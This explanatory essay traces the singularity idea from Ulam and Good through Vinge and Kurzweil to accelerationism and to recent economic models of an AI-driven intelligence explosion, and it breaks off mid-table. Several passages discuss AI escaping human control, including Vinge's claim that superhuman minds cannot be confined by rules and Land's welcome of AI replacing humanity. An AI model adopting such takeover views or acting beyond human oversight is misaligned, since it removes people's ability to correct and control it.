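# The technological singularity and accelerationism

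## What do people mean by the singularity, and what is accelerationism?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, usually because machines take over the work of improving machines. Accelerationism is a family of views that technological or capitalist change should go faster, or that nobody can slow it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea of the singularity, while accelerationism has separate roots in French philosophy of the 1970s. The British philosopher Nick Land and his circle at the University of Warwick connected the two in the 1990s, when they described capitalism as a process that would end in a singularity.

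The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a friend whose work ranged from quantum theory and game theory to computing machines. They had discussed how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live, as if history were approaching "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's remark is one sentence long. He gave no date or mechanism, did not mention thinking machines, and left it unclear which of the two men had chosen the word.

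In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, y = 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0. Applied to history, the metaphor describes change that speeds up without limit as some date approaches, and at that date the old formula gives no answer. If Ulam meant "essential" singularity in the technical sense, he meant a point near which a function behaves more erratically than 1/x, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value. He may only have meant "important". But on the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is how mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they know it, and that method cannot reach a singularity. The metaphor therefore combines runaway speed and the failure of prediction, though later writers did not always adopt both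 ideas.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician Irving John Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make.

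The argument skips a small step between "better than people can design" and "better than itself". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied it in *The Singularity*. People designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are. It can therefore design something better than anything people can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each machine after that.

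This argument shows that each machine would be more intelligent than the one before, but it doesn't establish an explosion because it doesn't show how large the gains would be. If each gain were half as large as the last, intelligence would keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because whether the gains grow or shrink depends on how fast the research gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

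Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that an opponent has to choose which to deny. The first is that there will be human-level AI before long. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and the third is that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He also granted that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared across systems, which a critic might reject.

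Chalmers also separated Good's argument from another that is often presented with it, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, so the model has infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Chalmers accepted this but replied that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so there could be a very long way to go before those limits mattered.

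In his famous sentence, Good wrote that people can stop inventing after the first such machine only if it proves "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. Oddly, the method of control is to come from the machine itself. Readers can easily miss the condition because Chalmers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both end their quotations just before it, and Good's own concluding section leaves it out.

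He was not casual about the outcome, though. His paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he tried to price one. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess at the design was better: a very large artificial neural network that learns by reinforcement and handles language well. (He also thought its neurons might be linked by tiny radio transmitters.)

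### Vinge's limit and Kurzweil's curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the singularity through a problem in writing fiction. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry reprints the passage. Vinge complained that writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. He said that to set a story more than a century ahead, they had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. His complaint is about what writers can know of the future, so it would stand even if progress after the transition were slow.

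Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware. He saw four routes to such intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" would follow, and he called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded".

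He also described what would happen if he were wrong. The brain might compute far more than most people at the time believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of matching it. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and people would have powerful machines that never woke up. He thought that world might look like a golden age and the end of progress.

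For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary technical progress that had become very fast. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview that Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, Vinge said that technology was already so close to being out of control that human intervention was a weaker and weaker constraint. He also said that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

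Kurzweil's account starts from the trend and hardly depends on the wall. According to his "law of accelerating returns", which Kurzweil (2004) summed up in *What's Your Law?*, evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the one before and the rate of progress rises exponentially. He treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as the part of the curve where change is so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

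He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will amount to about 20,000. The second figure counts each decade at the speed it has reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is a little over 20,000. A smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000, which makes little difference to his argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with what they have created. He repeated both dates in 2024.

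Kurzweil forecasts exponential growth, not the curve of 1/x, though he too uses that function to explain the word "singularity". An exponential never reaches infinity, and he says outright that growth will stay finite and will only look vertical to people who have not merged with their machines. An exponential also has no "knee" where it turns explosive, although he places the present close to one. The apparent knee moves when the scale of the graph changes.

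Kurzweil's main historical evidence is a chart of turning points from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, which plots the time to the next event against the time before the present. On logarithmic axes the points fall near a straight line. Life appeared a little under four billion years ago, and the next event on the chart came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the Web fourteen years after that. In both cases the gap is roughly half the time between the first event and the present, and gaps that keep halving in this way shrink to nothing at the present, whenever that is. Someone in 1900 who knew recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones could probably have drawn much the same line ending in 1900. Kurzweil answers the charge of hand-picking by pointing to fifteen lists from different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia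 Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, that show the same pattern. The lists show that he didn't choose the events to suit himself, but they don't solve the deeper problem, because every compiler was also looking back from the present. The case for acceleration therefore has to rest on things people can measure as they happen, such as the price of computation.

### Three claims under one name

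By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the safety of advanced AI. He separated them into three schools and described a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

Kurzweil's school of accelerating change makes the modest claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds better than human will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, it holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as such a mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know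 its moves. Good's intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky counted himself, makes the modest claim that smarter minds can make minds smarter still, creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until it reaches superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work).

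The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the event horizon claim that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the explosion claim, since progress should outpace the old trend once machines do the work. The explosion and event horizon claims are also in tension, because "it will rush up to the physical limits" is itself a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

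Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the weakest. A poor chess player cannot guess Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win, so it is possible to know a lot about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Vinge did not hold to the strong version, since he offered guesses about the world after the singularity. In his 1993 paper, he estimates a date from a hardware trend, describes a loop in which intelligence builds more intelligence, and describes a limit to how far we can predict the future. These ideas span all three schools, so Yudkowsky's division is better for classifying claims than people.

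It also shows where the two adjectives in the usual definition come from. "Uncontrollable" is mostly Vinge's. He thought that people could not confine a superhuman mind or constrain it with rules without crippling it, and that competition would favor minds without such rules. In Good's version, the explosion is uncontrollable only if the proviso fails, because somebody is still in charge of a docile machine. Smooth acceleration does not imply loss of control. If people can forecast a process decades ahead, they have decades to prepare, and Kurzweil expects them to "gain power over our fates". He does think the singularity is inevitable, but people can prepare for something they cannot prevent.

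"Irreversible" is Kurzweil's own word. He argues that every stage builds on the last, and that by the end people will have merged with their technology, leaving no separate humanity to turn back. The law of accelerating returns is a reason to expect fast change, but it doesn't by itself make the change permanent. A large enough war could still undo a great deal, as Chalmers allows in his list of defeaters. The intelligence explosion is a stronger reason to expect permanence, because once machines far surpass people at every kind of thinking, anyone who wants to reverse the change has to outwit them or rely on their being docile. The event horizon implies neither adjective, since people might be unable to foresee what a machine will do and still be able to switch it off.

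Some more recent definitions require neither. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes the singularity as a fundamental break in history after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. This definition leaves open who controls whom. Several AI executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but the term has so many senses that listeners can learn little from such a claim unless the speaker specifies which one they mean.

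### Accelerationism and its branches

Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, popularized the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) as a label for the ideas of a group of French thinkers who wrote after the student and workers' revolt of May 1968. The central text is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. As a revolutionary path, they favored going further in the direction the world market was already moving, to "accelerate the process", over withdrawing from the market. They thought capitalism dissolved fixed social forms more thoroughly than any earlier system, an effect they called deterritorialization, but had not yet gone far enough. Noys also applied the label to Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976).

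Accelerationism has older precedents. In 1848, Karl Marx said he favored free trade because he thought it was destructive and would hasten the social revolution. Thinkers in this tradition wanted to speed up capitalism in order to get beyond it, and their reasoning did not depend on machines surpassing humans.

In the 1990s Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group around him at Warwick, kept the idea of acceleration but dropped the claim that it served any human purpose. They saw capitalism and technology as one self-reinforcing process that would end with artificial intelligence replacing humanity. Land later combined this view with the Dark Enlightenment, a movement against democracy and equality, and readers usually class his later work as right-wing accelerationism. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left accelerationism. They thought capitalism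 had begun to hold technology back, and they wanted to free technology from capitalism and use it for collective ends such as automating work.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to grow as fast as possible, and they do not oppose capitalism. The programmer Vitalik Buterin responded by proposing d/acc, which would prioritize speeding up defensive and decentralizing technologies. Far-right terrorists use the word "accelerationism" in a different sense, for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society.

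These branches disagree about politics, but they also differ in whether they expect a singularity, want one, or both. People tend to blur this distinction when they argue about them. Whether to expect a singularity is a question of evidence about growth, computers and research, but that evidence can't settle whether to want one, which depends on a person's values. Vinge expected the singularity and did not much look forward to it; he wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing such events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

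Land expected the machines to win and wrote about it with relish, though on his account what humans want makes no difference. The left accelerationists want a great deal from technology, but their program needs only automation that people direct, and an uncontrollable process would defeat its purpose. Supporters of effective accelerationism both expect and want intelligence to keep growing, and these two positions are in slight tension. They tend to describe this growth as something close to a law of nature, but they also campaign against people who want to slow it down, which makes sense only if those people might succeed.

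## What would make technological growth run away, and what would hold it back?

Good's argument leaves open whether each gain in intelligence would be larger or smaller than the one before. A short equation makes that question exact. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that nothing but A affects how fast it rises:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent e describes how much existing technology helps or hinders further progress. If e is 0, doubling A doubles the speed, so growth is exponential. If e is below 0, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If e is above 0, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

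Take k = 0.5 a year and start with A = 1. The equation then gives these values of A:

| Years | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The columns differ little after one year, but three years later one of them has grown past any finite value. With e at 0.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is the time in years, and at t = 4 this means dividing by zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes about fourteen months and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, much as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. In the exponential case, every doubling takes nearly seventeen months.

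### Returns to research

Economists derive e from an account of how research works. Charles Jones proposed one in 1995, and many models of AI research now start from it:

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·E^l

E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent l describes how much progress speeds up when more of them work at once. Economists usually put it at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent b describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays constant, percentage growth slows whenever b is above 0. According to Jones, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has also grown exponentially.

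AI could change this by supplying the effort. If A measures how efficiently software uses computers, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the right-hand side proportional to A^(1−b+l), so e equals l − b, and growth runs away only if l exceeds b.

Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = l/b is the returns to research. This is how many times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient, which gives four times as many AI researchers, and the loop speeds up. If r is 0.5, the same doubling gives only 1.4 times as many, and the loop slows down.

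Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has done much of the work applying this to AI. In its 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated software progress with computing power held constant and AI doing all the intellectual work. They used 1.2 as their central value of r, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If equal percentage steps within that range are equally likely, the probability that r is above 1 is about 58%.

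In September 2026 Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a working paper on the same question. According to Dong Jing's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, it cites other researchers' estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes the evidence as preliminary. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the central values l = 1.40 and b = 1.01 from the working paper, which make r about 1.39. It also quotes a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for one of the estimates of r that the working paper cites. An l above 1 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers working at the same time get more than twice as far, the opposite of the duplication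 that economists expect. It may be a sign that the data measure effort badly.

There is good reason to doubt the data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates were above 1, with wide intervals, and the working paper by Chan and colleagues builds on them. But counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came to language models from computer vision.

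They also estimated r from a blend of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, where 0.69 a year is one doubling a year, staff grew at about 0.85 and computing at 1.3. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, while training efficiency rose at about 1.1. When growth is steady, r is the ratio of output growth to input growth, which here is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true figure could be higher. On present evidence, r is too close to 1 for anyone to say with confidence whether it is above or below.

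All these figures concern efficiency, but an intelligence explosion is supposed to involve intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. If estimates of r also accounted for researchers becoming more intelligent, they could be higher, if intelligence matters much more than the number of researchers, or lower, since intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

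### Why the length of a generation matters

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. In practice, people or AI systems must design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help with the next. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) replaces the smooth equation with a series of generations, each with its own length and its own gain in A.

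He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. The first condition lets infinitely many generations fit in before some date, and the second ensures that A grows without limit over those generations.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, so they allow a singularity. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they rule one out. Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp the threshold is. If the nth generation takes 1/n, there is no singularity even if A multiplies by 2^A every time. If it takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly less, a gain of 1/n per generation is enough. The shortening of the generations produces the infinity, and the size of the gains hardly matters as long as they don't shrink too fast.

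Any floor on the length of a generation, however low, rules out a true singularity, because only finitely many generations can then happen before any given date. Growth can still be very fast. If each generation takes six months and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 within two and a half years. This sequence stays finite at every date, whereas the smooth equation with A² on the right reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord thinks we should by default expect growth of this kind, faster than any exponential but without a singularity. Kurzweil had come to a similar view by 2003, when he preferred an equation that gives an exponential of an exponential, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

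There seems very likely to be a minimum time that each round of technological improvement takes. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. A program can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so improving them alone should soon stop helping. AI might make any of these rounds many times shorter, but still not close to instantaneous.

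Ord's result also makes a runaway harder to recognize. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would never become infinite, but an economist using the standard equation would infer a date when it would. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future of the curve, so measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor exclude it. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for a runaway, but weaker evidence than the simple model implies.

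### Random timing and late warning

Research also advances in sudden jumps, at times nobody can predict. Li and colleagues added this to the growth equation in October 2026. In their model, improvements arrive at random, each multiplies A by some factor, and they come more often as A rises. The threshold is the same as without randomness, so an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and never happens if r is 1 or below. However, the model gives a range of possible dates for the explosion instead of a single date.

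To illustrate this they used r = 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. They also asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. These are the results, which they stress are not forecasts:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average months until infinity | Middle 90% of cases | Improvements needed to detect it | Average months left by then |
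|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the date is fairly predictable and the warning comes early. If it consists of a few breakthroughs, the date could fall almost anywhere within several years, and by the time the acceleration is clear, little time is left to respond. The imaginary observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and how large the acceleration would be. Someone watching from outside an AI company has none of this information, so they would get less warning in either case.

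As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about its timing shrinks in months but stays the same fraction of the time remaining. This is the uncertainty when r is known. When Li and colleagues instead drew r from a distribution matching the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, r was above 1 in 74% of cases. In those cases the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits were longer than five years and 7% were longer than ten. The average wait was infinite, because an r barely above 1 delays the explosion almost indefinitely.

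They confirmed Ord's point about delay in their own model. If every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, A never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months, so A grows from a thousand to a million in one period and to a trillion in the next.

### Chalmers's premises

The equations start from the point at which AI does the research. In his 2010 argument, Chalmers also has to explain how machines reach that point. His premises lead from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, and he defends each one separately.

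He gives two arguments that human-level AI can be built. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would be as intelligent as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Someone who rejects this premise has to hold either that the brain does something no machine can copy or that the engineering is too hard even with centuries to work on it.

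The premise that human-level AI will lead to superhuman AI depends on how the human-level AI is built. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because engineers can add computing power, data or better algorithms. Brain emulation is a harder case, because people could run an emulated brain faster but might not understand it well enough to make it more intelligent.

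For the last step, Chalmers relies on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% better at design can build one that is another 10% better, and so on, the gains compound and pass any fixed level after enough generations. But the thesis doesn't limit how long each generation takes. The word "soon" in his premises therefore needs a separate defense, which he bases mainly on the speed of computers.

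The proportionality thesis is the weakest part of the argument, since it amounts to assuming that research doesn't get harder faster than the researchers get better. Thorstad criticizes it for this reason. Chalmers considered diminishing returns, limits to intelligence and the possibility that design ability improves without other abilities following. He thought all of these less likely to prevent a singularity than people deciding not to bring one about. Given how close the estimates of r are to 1, he was probably too confident that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent one. However, his conclusion requires only enough compounding to get far past human ability, which is weaker than a singularity in the mathematical sense because growth could then stop.

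### Complexity and S-curves

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that research runs into a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further. Allen and Greaves thought that faster hardware was useless without software to match, and that writing such software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, which was advancing slowly.

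Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves claimed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He also argued that software improves quickly. Over fifteen years, better algorithms had made solving one standard planning problem about 43,000 times faster, compared with about 1,000 times from faster processors. The genome argument is weak, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. A better reply is that engineers later built capable AI by training large neural networks, without first working out how people think, so Allen and Greaves were wrong about what the software would require.

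The exponent b still captures their general point. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a substantial brake, but it amounts to only about four doublings of research effort. The number of transistors doubled more than twenty times over the same period, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while r is still well above 1, so the complexity brake slows research but doesn't determine whether it runs away.

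The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential, then slows and flattens out at a ceiling. A rabbit population in a field grows this way, and so do sales of a new product. An observer near the bottom can't tell the two curves apart, because at 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is only 1% lower than that of a pure exponential. Modis fitted an S-curve to historical turning points similar to those Kurzweil used and concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak.

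Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over as each old one flattens out, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so that many S-curves join into one long exponential. That has been true of computing for a century, but nothing guarantees that another technology will follow the current one. Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about how high it is, and his fit has the same hindsight problem as Kurzweil's chart.

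Ord lists several ceilings that could limit an intelligence explosion. An optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data may also lack some kinds of knowledge. An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, and different explosions could stop at different levels.

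### Bottlenecks

The best objection to a runaway is that research needs more than researchers. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use computing power, and AI cannot copy computing power the way it copies itself. If software improves while the number of chips stays the same, more and more AI researchers will share the same machines.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with a number, ρ. At ρ = 0, each extra researcher helps, but less than the one before. Ho and Whitfill calculate that in this case computing's two-thirds share of research spending cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which puts all of their estimates below 1. When ρ is below 0, adding researchers can speed up research only to a limit. If thinking and computing have equal weights, that limit is 2^(−1/ρ) times the original pace,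 which is 2 times at ρ = −1, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times at ρ = −0.1. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), examines ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirty times. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate from data on leading AI labs how well thinking can replace computing power, but the answer depended on how they set up the model. One version found that thinking and computing power were substitutes, which would let a runaway continue on a fixed stock of chips if r were high enough, while the other found that they were strong complements, which would soon stop it.

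Those who expect a runaway reply that the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude. If ρ were strongly negative, they argue, a shortage of one or the other should have become a hard limit by now, but research has continued. They add that better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models. The first argument is less convincing if progress depends on experiments at nearly full scale, since the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips and the number of such experiments hasn't risen nearly as much. Ho and Whitfill want to settle the question by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Such experiments would be much more useful than another estimate from old data.

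Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the argument to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They noted that the parts of an economy that improve fastest become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, while essential activities that improve slowly come to dominate. Farming, for example, has become vastly more productive and is now a tiny part of rich economies. If AI automates nearly everything, growth may come to depend on the few remaining tasks.

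This constraint lasts only as long as some essential task cannot be automated. If every task can be, some of the same paper's models have growth rates that rise forever while output stays finite, and in others output becomes infinite at a finite date. Slow sectors are therefore a strong reason to doubt that partial automation would produce explosive growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt that full automation would. Even a fully automated economy would need energy, materials and time for things to grow, cure or be built.

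### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and that adoption takes decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In risky fields such as medicine, regulation and the danger of mistakes slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, however capable it becomes in the laboratory.

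Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicts that AI research tools will become reliable at many tasks they used to manage only occasionally, without transforming whole fields. Mathematics already looks like an exception. In September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to succeed in a field like mathematics, where people can easily check results without a laboratory, a patient or a planning permit.

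Their account of adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories, but an intelligence explosion in software would not require either to adopt AI first, because the company that builds an AI researcher would also be its first user. GovAI reports that the share of one company's internal research work done by AI systems with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% within five months. A reader who replied on Interconnects argued that once AI can do all the programming, people working unaided would need perhaps five more years to automate the rest of AI research, and less time with help from the AI programmers.

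Slow adoption would still hold back the loop of AI improving AI if AI research depends on people using AI outside the laboratory. A laboratory that improves its models only against its own tests may end up with models that are good only at those tests, because the experience that would make them good at medicine or engineering comes from people using them in those fields. Slow adoption would also leave a gap, with AI advancing by many years inside a few companies while daily life changed at its usual pace.

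### How large a finite burst could be

Few if any of the people who build these models believe that anything will become infinite. Physicists treat an infinity in an equation as a sign that the equation has stopped describing the world and that something it left out now dominates. Ord suggests reading the singularity in growth models the same way, with one exception. If A measures the average time a system runs between mistakes, it can become infinite simply because the system has stopped making mistakes, though the system may still be bad at things the measure doesn't cover.

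His own guess is that capability would grow exponentially while people do the research. As AI takes over, generations would get shorter and growth would speed up until the generation time reaches its floor. Growth would then continue as a much faster exponential and finally level off as capability nears a ceiling. For a time the curve would look like the beginning of a singularity, and the model would describe that period correctly but not how it ends.

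Such a burst could be enormous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, argues that a century of technological progress in ten years is likely even on conservative assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which allows for a ceiling, gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Even without infinite growth, ten years of progress within one would leave laws, schools and safety research a decade behind. Ord adds that a loop would have the same effect if it made research ten times as fast and never accelerated beyond that.

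In the worked example, it matters little that A would never actually become infinite. If the equation with e = 0.5 stops working five weeks before its singularity, A has already risen 1,600-fold in 3.9 years. Exponential growth starting at the same rate would take almost fifteen years to produce the same increase.

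## Is progress accelerating in that way now?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were partly joking (13 November was von Foerster's birthday), but the date came from a serious fit of a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population data. A month before that date, Li and colleagues remarked that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

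The forecast was this formula, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. They suggested that a larger population might grow faster because people can communicate and combine their efforts against nature, whereas animals in a crowded space compete, which slows their growth. Their e is about 1 in the previous section's growth equation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at five and a half years either way.

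Here is the formula beside United Nations estimates of what happened:

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula, growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
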